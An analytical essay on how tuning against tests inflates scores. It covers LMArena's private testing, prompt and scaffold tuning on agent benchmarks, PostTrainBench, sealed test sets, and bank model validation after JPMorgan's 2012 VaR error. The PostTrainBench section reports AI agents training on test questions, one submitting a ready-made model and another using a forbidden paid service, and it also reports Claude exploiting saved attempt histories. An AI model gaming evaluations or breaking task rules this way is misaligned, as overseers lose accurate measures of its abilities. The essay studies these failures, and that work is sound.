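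LMArena is therefore right that luck adds little once a model has thousands of votes. It also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is true for developers, but the resulting ranking can still mislead readers. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a model family that was weaker on average overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose among several versions while the rival submitted only one. Even if every score in such a ranking were accurate, the order would still depend partly on how many versions each developer could test.

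Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same image model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference was noise because the margins of error overlapped. This was correct, but a developer free to publish either score would still gain about 6 points on average by choosing the higher one.

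They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to be final candidates. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, which is some evidence that voters preferred one version, though it comes from a single pair. Comparing different versions is also probably closer to what a developer does in practice, since a developer has no reason to test 27 identical models.

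### When the votes are also training material

A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every request users send to that model, so testing more versions brings in more requests. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of requests it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues used the share of contests involving each developer's models to estimate how much data the developer had received. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together had 29.7%. The differences came partly from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.

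LMArena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of contests, and that the researchers had reached 8.8% by leaving out models such as Llama. The two sides were mostly counting different things. Singh and colleagues applied that figure, 8.9% in the revised paper, only to fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights raises it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often because users want to see them. That explains the imbalance, but the companies with the best models still get the most data.

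To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick the better answer between each copy's and that of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The increase from the first to the last is about 26 percentage points, or 112% in relative terms.

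The 112% figure became the most quoted number in the dispute. LMArena objected that it did not come from Chatbot Arena, since no human had voted. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking, but that correlation describes models in general and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena requests. The experiment shows that training on Arena conversations helps a small model with similar requests when another AI model judges the answers. It does not show how many places the model would gain in a ranking by human voters, or that any company trained on its Arena data.

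Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, barely changed, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues concluded that the benefit was specific to Arena. They may be right, but a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of whether a model has become better at conversation in general.

Arena should be harder to prepare for because its questions change. In a 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena said that about 70% of each month's requests are new, so no model can predict its test. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests Cohere received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. Even if the other requests are new, a developer can learn what kinds of questions people ask and what kinds of answers they like. The experimental Maverick's long answers and emoticons would appeal to voters even on questions the model had never seen.

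The researchers also raised a problem with how Arena retires models. They counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. Retired models keep their scores from older contests while the questions change. For example, requests in Russian grew from 1% of all requests in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through such a change reordered the whole ranking. The simulation shows that retirement can distort scores, but it doesn't measure how much it has distorted Arena's.

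### Arena's rules and customers in late 2026

LMArena promised in 2025 that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. By late October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treated any score that included votes from before release as "preliminary" until the model had enough new ones, however many versions the developer had tested. The policy did not specify a number. If Arena counts both old and new votes, any error due to luck in the old ones shrinks only gradually. An 11-point error from 3,000 early votes would still be about 7 points after another 2,000.

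Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models, and it has a rule that closely fits the Maverick case. A developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it has retested it. The April version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), had the same rule but also let a developer choose the system prompt when Arena tested a public model. The October version dropped that permission.

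Developers may still test several unreleased versions of a model. Arena sends them the results privately, and they can withdraw a version before its test is complete. But once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena permanently publish the scores of all versions, and that it limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal.

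The leaderboard became a company in April 2025 and in September launched a paid service for AI developers and other companies. In its announcement, *AI Evaluations*, LMArena promised to evaluate all public models by the same method regardless of commercial interest. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualized revenue from the service rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue is not guaranteed to recur.

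Investors put $100 million into Arena in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that they added $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Arena therefore needs to keep the business of companies whose models it ranks.

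None of this shows that a customer can buy a better rank. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of its work. Singh and colleagues found that the public data leaves out the private tests, so outsiders can't check those in the same way. The paid service also brings Arena closer to configuring, because it sells developers information that helps them improve the models Arena then ranks. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that it competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training models.

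### Registering every attempt

Blind judges and separate staff cannot correct for unreported attempts. Clinical trials have the same problem, since a drug company could run several and publish only the one that went well. Leading medical journals have therefore required researchers since 2005 to register a trial before enrolling the first patient.

A leaderboard could do much the same. Before anyone votes, the developer would register each version it wants to test, including its prompt and settings, and say how many votes will end the test. The organiser would give each version a number and later publish all the scores, including those of withdrawn versions. If developers want to keep unreleased products secret, the organiser could publish the scores without names, or at least the number of attempts. Readers need the number of attempts to judge how much of a winning score could be luck, which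 is up to about 13 points for the best of 27 versions with 3,000 votes each.

Registration has drawbacks and loopholes. Some developers would test less if rivals could see their failures, and would lose feedback that might have improved their models. Others would test several versions privately with paid voters and register only the best one. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the organiser sees only its answers and cannot easily confirm that it is the registered version.

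Arena could more simply run a held-out test, counting only votes cast after the developer names its final version. The other versions could then stay private, though some developers would still get more attempts than others. A held-out test would not have been enough in Meta's case, because voters would probably have kept preferring the experimental Maverick. Arena would also have had to check that it was ranking the version people could download.

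## Prompts, scaffolds and AI agents tuned on the test that grades them

Meta tuned a model to suit Arena's voters. A company that rents a model can also fit its system to a test by changing only the prompt and the scaffold.

For example, the engineers of the late-parcel assistant run it on the 200 past requests and read the failures. In one, it confused two customers with the same name, so they add an instruction to ask for a postcode. In another, it refunded a parcel that had already arrived, so they give it a tool that checks the courier's records. They also change the scaffold so that it tries three more times when the courier's website fails to respond, and stops and calls a human after ten steps without progress.

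These changes will probably help next month's customers too. But suppose the engineers also add a note that one warehouse sent its orders twice in the first week of March. The note will never help with another request, but it fixes four of the 200, so it raises the score as much as a useful instruction that fixes four others.

### Agent benchmarks without held-out tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University, 2024) gave an early and thorough account of how developers overfit agents to benchmarks. Agent benchmarks are small, typically a few hundred tasks, and a developer can program knowledge of those tasks directly into the scaffold. In principle, a lookup table of answers would score 100% on many of these benchmarks. The paper describes this kind of overfitting as a much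 more serious problem than contamination of a model's training data.

They proposed that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out material should differ from what its developers worked on. They then checked 17 agent benchmarks against this rule:

| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|
| One task in fixed conditions, such as US school maths problems | New items of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
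| One task in changing conditions, such as booking flights on sites that get redesigned | Items from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | New tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | New domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set or a stated plan to create one. Seven had no held-out set and no plan for one. The researchers often had to guess how general a benchmark's designers meant it to be, so some of the classifications are debatable.

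Kapoor and colleagues' main example was STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP scored 35.8%, over 10 percentage points more than the next agent. Its developers had written routines for WebArena's tasks. To reach a Reddit user's profile, for example, STeP added a fixed ending to the web address, a method that would fail if Reddit changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues thought this was a sensible design for developers solving tasks they knew in advance. But a company choosing an agent for its own websites could easily take 35.8% as a forecast of its performance there. They held benchmark designers responsible, because removing shortcuts from one benchmark is easier than inspecting every agent for them.

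Retry rules can also make a scaffold look better than it is. Kapoor and colleagues ran a plain model up to five times on each of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, stopping once its program passed the example tests supplied with the problem. When they increased the randomness slightly with each attempt, the plain model was about as accurate as the best elaborate agents, one of which cost over 50 times as much.

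### How much of the gain survives on new tasks

By 2026 researchers were mostly leaving this tuning to language models. In GEPA, a widely used method, one model reads records of another model's attempts and rewrites the other model's prompt, and GEPA keeps the versions that score well.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applied GEPA to an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. GEPA learned from 24 questions and used another 24 to choose among seven versions of the prompts. The researchers then tested the chosen version on 500 questions about topics that appeared in neither group. The score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 out of 1 on the 24 questions used for choosing, and from 0.702 to 0.781 on the 500 new ones, so about 40% of the gain carried over.

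Lumer and colleagues attribute the lost gain to choosing the prompt on a small, noisy test, which is the same problem as picking the luckiest of fifty assistants. Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of memorised answers to the training questions, but this list does not explain the loss. The questions used for choosing were on different topics, so the answers could not have helped there, and the list did not raise the score even on the questions it answered.

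Mitra and Mahmud's *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found a smaller loss. Across 17 tuned prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the questions used to choose the prompts and 5.2 points on new ones. In three of the 12 runs that improved on the first set, accuracy on the new questions fell. In a separate check, accuracy reached 95.3% when the tuning program could learn from the test questions, compared with 73.4% when it could not.

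The losses can be worse. *MAGE* (2026) reports that prompts tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the untuned prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 items, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026), GEPA expanded a 5-line prompt to 103 lines, organised as lessons from particular tasks. The agent improved on those tasks, but when the test also included new tasks, it passed 54.5% overall, against 56.8% for the untuned agent. The percentages fit a total of 44 runs, which would make the difference a single run. The three researchers also work for a company whose own method ranked first.

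Scaffolds give mixed results too. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had models rewrite their own scaffolds using 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Another 10 tasks were used to choose a version and 34 for the final test. The average success rate across three models was 63.2% both before and after. The researchers call this severe overfitting, which seems too strong. In another experiment, tuning and scoring on the same tasks raised the first-attempt success rate by only 2 points, so there was little gain to lose. Retries helped far more. With five attempts per task and the tests used to identify a success, the original scaffold reached 82.0% and the rewriting method 79.0%.

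Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, got a real improvement by using a broader mix of tasks. Models rewrote a 49-line scaffold using 60 tasks from each of five benchmarks, and Xu tested the results on other tasks from the same five. Two strong models gained about 5 points. A weaker one gained less than 2, which could be chance, and another ended below its starting score. In early trials, the scaffolds had filled up with fixes for single tasks, so Xu limited how many lines a model could add in each round.

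*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that gains carried over. At Weco AI, an agent proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days. The program kept only the seven that improved results on data the agent being rewritten never saw. The last version matched or beat the company's hand-built agent on four outside benchmarks. These two studies differ from the less successful ones in too many ways to identify a single cause, but both tuned on varied tasks and measured the result on tasks not used in tuning.

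Even then, *TextReg* (2026) warns that a tuned prompt can do well on held-out items from the original source and still do worse on harder or related ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. Its organisers hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the games. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game the researchers had not seen, but stayed at 0% on another.

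The organisers concluded that such gains do not carry over to unseen games. The 97.1% figure contradicts that. It would be fairer to say that nobody could have predicted which games would benefit. The organisers keep 110 of the 135 games private and use no special scaffold for the official ranking. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that by July 2026 agents were close to the maximum on the 25 public games, but that their performance on the private ones remains unknown.

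### PostTrainBench: an AI configures another AI

In these studies a model rewrote prompts or code. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the larger job of training another model. Each agent received a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one powerful processor. It had to make the base model score well on the benchmark, using any data and training method. Four base models and seven benchmarks gave 28 combinations.

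The instructions forbade agents to train on the test data, alter the grading software or submit a different model. Another language model checked whether the agent in each run had trained on test data or swapped the model, and flagged runs received the base model's original score.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models without further training and 51.1% for the assistant versions released by their developers. Much of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the base models reached 18.1% when shown worked examples. The agents could beat the developers on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67%.

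Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for the official version of that base model.

The inspections flagged contamination 23 times across five agents, including 12 times in Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Some agents trained directly on test questions, while others wrote training examples aimed at the questions their model had failed. In a separate case, after repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made assistant model instead of one it had trained. The evidence is weak for Rank and colleagues' suggestion that more capable agents break the rules more often, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. The inspecting model may also have missed some violations or flagged runs that broke no rules.

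Even the agents that followed every rule were tuning on the test, because they had a script that scored their model on the target benchmark and could use it throughout the ten hours. Researchers have since begun tuning the agents as well. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise PostTrainBench scores by giving the agent a more structured workflow. PostTrainBench is therefore becoming development data for the people who build those systems.

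### Why withholding the test works better than a rule

An agent can break a rule without recognising that it applies. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test questions for function calling because a public website stored them under the label "train". An agent can also lose track of a rule it has already noted. In another run, the same model noted after two and a half hours that it must not use a paid AI service to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, after many failed attempts, it used one. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could see.

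In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents build machine-learning models for eight datasets. The agents could not open the validation examples, and a separate program returned only a score. Some agents made several hundred attempts, but the researchers found no overfitting. They then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data.

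That comparison changed the instructions and the access together, and some of the second group's datasets were smaller or deliberately mislabelled, so it cannot show how much harm access alone did. Still, an agent cannot train on examples it cannot open, whatever its instructions. Bertran and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a stricter version of the Ladder, which told the agents only whether they had beaten their previous best. These agents did at least as well as those that saw exact scores.

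Software barriers can leak in unexpected places. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts. Xu avoided one such leak by adding the answers and the grading tests only after the agent had finished. Such barriers cannot remove test items that a model memorised during its original training.

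### When the same model family also grades

Language models often grade answers that a simple program cannot check, such as essays or advice. If one company's models write the prompt, do the task and grade the result, they may share biases and miss the same errors. Suppose the grading model gives too much credit to confident answers. The model that tunes the prompt will then push answers to sound more confident, and the score will rise even if the answers are no better. Testing on a sealed set of questions won't reveal the problem if the same model grades the answers.

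Because Lumer and colleagues used OpenAI models for all three jobs, they had a judge from another model family check the result. The gain persisted, which is reassuring about their agent, though two families trained on similar text could still share some errors.

In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, the largest gain on new questions was 26.3 points, on a privacy test where GPT-5 both wrote the prompts and judged quality. Large gains can be real, since one model also gained 23.8 points on an instruction-following test graded by ordinary software. But GPT-5's two roles make the privacy gain look suspicious, and only a different grader could show whether it was real. People can check a sample of the grades, and for tasks with a definite outcome, such as issuing a refund, a program can check the database.

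### The case for letting teams test their own work

Separation has a drawback, because the people who configure a system learn the most from seeing where it fails a test. Anthropic recommends that product teams make evaluations as routine as automated tests of code. It tried several arrangements and found it most effective to have a dedicated team maintain the testing infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run the tests.

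Anthropic argues that the people closest to users are best placed to define success. Writing a test forces them to be specific about unusual cases, which two engineers can disagree about even after reading the same product description. Anthropic's web search team, for example, had to write some questions that Claude should look up and others it should answer from memory. Testing only the first kind might have produced an assistant that searched for almost everything.

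Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures. That is enough to detect a large improvement early on, but too few to measure a success rate reliably enough to give to customers. With 50 tasks and a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, even if no one has tuned on the tasks.

Insiders also find faults in the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, until an Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the correct answer was listed as "96.124991…" and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. An outsider who only ran the test would have published the badly misleading 42%. But a developer has more reason to investigate a low score than a high one, so faults that raise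 scores may go unnoticed for longer.

### When a low score is the reassuring one

Tests of dangerous capabilities reverse the usual incentive. Suppose a developer tests whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, and will release the model if it usually fails. The developer benefits from a low score, and a mediocre scaffold can produce one without any cheating. The people who validate the model must therefore be good at configuring it, or they will mistake their own poor configuration for the model's limits.

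That mistake can be large. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7% in OpenCode, a general-purpose one. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, so a tester who had only OpenCode would have concluded that GPT-5.1 Codex Max could barely do the task. Claude Opus 4.5 showed no such gap, so testers can't apply a standard correction.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) gives a more extreme example, from a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold led the model to repeat the question as its second search, and in 128 attempts it never reached the page it needed. With a tuned scaffold, the model searched for the name it had just identified and answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. Zero successes in 128 attempts would normally put the true success rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but that limit applies only to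 the scaffold the tester used.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks can reveal some of the abilities that a poor scaffold hides. In one experiment in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tuning raised the success rate by 25 points, and 21 of those points came from tasks that the untuned agent had already solved at least once in 64 attempts. However, seven tasks became solvable only after tuning.

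Fitting the scaffold to the task is partly legitimate in this kind of test, because an attacker would also study each failure and try again. A score from an untuned agent is therefore weak evidence of what a determined person could achieve. Tuning goes too far when the scaffold contains the solution, because the score then measures the testers' skill. *ARC-AGI-3* excludes special scaffolds from its ranking for much the same reason. This makes sense for measuring how well a model handles something new on its own, but it would be dangerous in a test meant to rule out misuse.

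### An open set for tuning and a sealed set for the final score

One set of tasks can give the configuring team feedback while a second set produces a credible figure. The parcel company's engineers could read every failure among their 200 requests and change whatever they liked, while someone outside the team kept later requests hidden from them and ran only the final version on those. Kapoor and colleagues' rule implies that if the company planned to use the assistant for a new kind of request, such as damaged goods, the hidden set would need to include requests of that kind.

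When the test measures a dangerous capability, the validators do the tuning. They use the developer's best scaffold and advice from its engineers, and tune on the development tasks until more work stops raising the score. They then run the sealed tasks, allowing as many attempts as a real attacker could make. If the score is much lower on the sealed tasks, the scaffold probably contained solutions to the development tasks. If both scores are low, the model may lack the capability or the validators may not have been skilled enough to bring it out, so they should report how much time and money they spent on tuning.

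In both cases, the people who configure the system can freely share what they know with the people who validate it, but the validators should send back only the final result. Engineers should sometimes find out why the system failed a sealed task, but that task then joins the development set and someone has to write a new one. This costs more for agents than for simple questions. One complete run of PostTrainBench with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $1,500, mostly for processor rental and model use.

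## Bank models: independent validation and the JPMorgan losses of 2012

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much money they could lose on a bad day. Most of these models are statistical formulas rather than AI, but large banks still have whole departments to test them. US supervisors were asking for independent testing by 2000. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later summarized its guidance from that year in three principles: independence, documentation, and cost versus benefits (OCC, 2006).

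### Who does what under the 2011 guidance

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and the OCC expanded this advice in *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued as SR 11-7 by the Federal Reserve and as Bulletin 2011-12 by the OCC. The guidance, which became the standard reference, divides the work among four parties. Developers build a model. Its owner, usually the business unit that uses it, is responsible for its performance and for having it validated. Validators test it, and should generally be people who neither develop nor use it and have no stake in the result. Internal auditors check whether the process as a whole works.

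The two agencies wanted validators to provide effective challenge, which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. This depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have the right incentives if they lose nothing by finding a fault, for example because their pay does not depend on the model's launch. They are competent if they can follow the mathematics well enough to criticise it. They have influence if someone acts on their findings, which takes formal authority, seniority and support from management. The Central Bank of the UAE similarly requires that validators be free to "express, hold and defend" views that differ from those of developers and management.

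Validation has three parts. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, validators assess conceptual soundness by checking whether the design, variables and assumptions make sense. In ongoing monitoring, they check whether the bank still uses the model as intended and whether its customers or the economy have changed. In outcomes analysis, they compare predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 5% did, it needs work. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses data from a period not used to build the model, much like a held-out test. Most of the AI evaluations in the earlier cases consist only of outcomes analysis.

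Developers may do some of the validation, and the agencies thought they were sometimes best suited to it. But an independent party must then review their work critically and carry out additional checks. This is close to what Anthropic recommends for its product teams, who write most of their own tests, with a sceptical reviewer added.

### How JPMorgan halved its risk figure

JPMorgan Chase already had a separate group for reviewing models when it suffered one of the best-known model failures in banking. Its Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits, and the office's London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies will repay their debts. Their positions were so large that rivals called one of the traders the London Whale. A task force of the bank's own managers reported on the affair in January 2013, and the US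 Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page report that March.

The bank limited its traders' risk using value at risk, or VaR. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in twenty. According to the Senate report, the Chief Investment Office pushed the whole bank over its $125 million VaR limit for four days in January 2012. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit to $140 million.

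A quantitative analyst in London had nearly finished building a new VaR model for their boss, a trading manager. The traders thought the old model overstated their risk, and the office wanted a model that would satisfy new capital rules. The task force found that the analyst had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than the office provided.

The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the traders, had to approve the model. Its reviewers compared the model's figures with actual profits and losses on only some trading days in a two-month period, because the analyst told them the office lacked data for a longer test. According to CFO magazine, the reviewers also noticed that staff calculated VaR in spreadsheets, which the reviewers called "error prone". Henrico Dolfing (2024), a consultant who writes about failed projects, quotes the task force's finding that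 staff worked by "copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another".

The group approved the model at the end of January anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation. The office never automated it, and neither the group nor the office's risk managers followed up. Shortly before the approval, the analyst had forwarded the reviewers an email from the trading manager pointing out that the office was over its limit. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the operational problems.

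For 27 January, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million.

Part of that reduction came from an arithmetic mistake. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that a formula error had lowered the office's VaR. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates:

(new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

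It divided by their sum instead:

(new − old) / (new + old)

The spreadsheet's result is always half the correct one. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct formula gives a move of 9.5% and the spreadsheet gives 4.8%. VaR is proportional to the size of the moves that go into it, so halving every move would halve the VaR. The task force said only that the error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR. It could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet, and nobody has published how much of the $66 million reduction came from the error and how much from the intended changes to the model.

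By the end of March the portfolio had tripled to $157 billion in face value. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, and Dolfing puts the penalties that followed at $1.02 billion.

The faulty VaR figure did not cause the whole loss. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the portfolio's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly raised the limits or ignored them. They might have responded the same way to a correct figure. But the switch to the new model ended a warning that had already reached the chief executive, just as the traders were adding to their positions.

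The bank's own account of the affair raises the same problem of self-assessment. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, called it an "inside job" and noted that the task force's views on Dimon matched Dimon's own. Two days earlier, JPMorgan Chase had told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2013) that a board committee had reviewed the events with separate lawyers and an outside expert, and agreed in substance with the task force. Senate investigators, who had no stake in the bank, were much harsher about its managers but accepted the finding about the spreadsheet, so that finding is probably reliable.

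### What the review group lacked

The Model Review Group was independent on paper, and its reviewers were competent enough to spot the most important weakness, but they lacked data, among other things. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, losses exceed a correct VaR on one day in twenty and a VaR half that size on about one day in five.

In a 20-day test, reviewers would therefore expect one such loss if the model were right and about four if its VaR were half the true value. If they flagged the model only at four or more such losses, they would miss the halved VaR 39% of the time. Over a year of 250 trading days, they would expect 12 or 13 such losses from a correct model and about 51 from the faulty one, and would almost certainly notice the difference. But the version the group tested may not have contained the error, in which case even a year of data would not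 have revealed it.

Reviewers needed to test the spreadsheet that would produce the daily figure as well as the mathematical design. Arena had a similar problem with Meta's Maverick, when its voters judged one version and the public received another. Someone could have caught JPMorgan's error by independently recalculating a few days' VaR after the model went into use.

The halving of the VaR should have been a warning, but everyone expected the figure to fall. The Senate report quotes an internal email from before the approval that predicted a 44% reduction. If the new model had doubled the VaR, the traders would surely have checked the spreadsheet cell by cell. Forensic Legibility, an anonymous collection of case studies, points out that the reviewers assessed whether the method was defensible but gave too little weight to the fact that it would make its proposers' own positions look safer.

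Above all, the group lacked influence, or did not use what it had. As far as the two reports show, nobody overruled it. It attached a condition to its approval, but the office could ignore the condition and keep using the model. The office's own risk managers were in no stronger a position. CFO reports that some of them did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions.

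JPMorgan later tried to correct this. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation" and said the bank had strengthened the model review group and checked all its market VaR models, according to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. The board's committee recommended that directors receive more systematic reports on model approvals. It also wanted a committee of directors to have a say in hiring or firing the chief risk officer, which would make it harder for managers to remove someone who objected.

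### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. They also withdrew related documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and its handbook for examiners on model risk, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. The new text keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is looser in most other respects:

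| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is for | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Validators | Generally staff with no role in development or use, and no stake | People with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Developers' own tests | Need independent review and additional checks | Need review, with more tests "if warranted" |
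| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Simple spreadsheet arithmetic | No explicit exclusion | Excluded |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Supervisors will not criticize banks solely for departing from the new guidance. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains.

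The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". JPMorgan's experience partly supports them, since the bank had the right structure but its validators did a poor review. But an outside examiner can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the head of trading, whereas judging the rigour of a review means redoing much of it. If supervisors put less weight on structure, they need to spend more time reading the reviews.

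Banks may now also use a model before validation is complete if there is an urgent business need, provided that they tell the people affected about its limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use. This exception would be risky in a case like JPMorgan's, because traders who have just broken a risk limit are likely to think their need is urgent. A sensible bank would let someone other than the model's owner decide what counts as urgent, and would keep the old limit in force until validation was finished.

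The exclusion of spreadsheet arithmetic would probably not have exempted the model JPMorgan used in 2012, because the faulty division was one step in a complex statistical calculation, which still counts as a model. But the exclusion creates a risk that banks will stop checking simpler spreadsheets that supply data to such models.

### Models that a bank cannot inspect

Banks buy many of their models, and vendors often keep the code and data secret. The 2011 guidance applied equally to bought and in-house models. *Validating Vendor Models*, by the consultancy RiskSpan, quotes the guidance's expectation that vendors monitor their models' performance and analyse the outcomes. RiskSpan adds that vendors' documents usually leave out most of what a validator needs, so the bank's model owner has to request it or write it. The owner should also record every adjustable setting and give a reason for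 keeping or changing the vendor's default. A bank that changes those settings is configuring the model, even if it cannot see the code or data.

The Federal Reserve's current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* acknowledges that a vendor may not share a model's code, data or methodology with a bank, but still treats validation as important. The bank or an outside party can validate the model. Under the guidance, the bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and evaluate any changes made to suit the bank's business.

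The guidance does not cover generative AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave each bank to decide on suitable controls under its general risk management. Other kinds of AI remain covered, so the guidance applies to a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants but not to a language model that summarises their applications for a loan officer. The guidance therefore leaves out the models that are hardest to inspect. According to KPMG, the agencies said in April that they planned to ask the industry for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

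A bank could still apply the old principles to a rented language model. To check the model's summaries of loan applications, it can take several hundred past applications, have experienced loan officers list the facts that matter in each, and have someone outside the project count how many of those facts the summaries omit or get wrong. Private records are better than a public benchmark, which the vendor may have trained on. The bank should record the prompt and the exact model version, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

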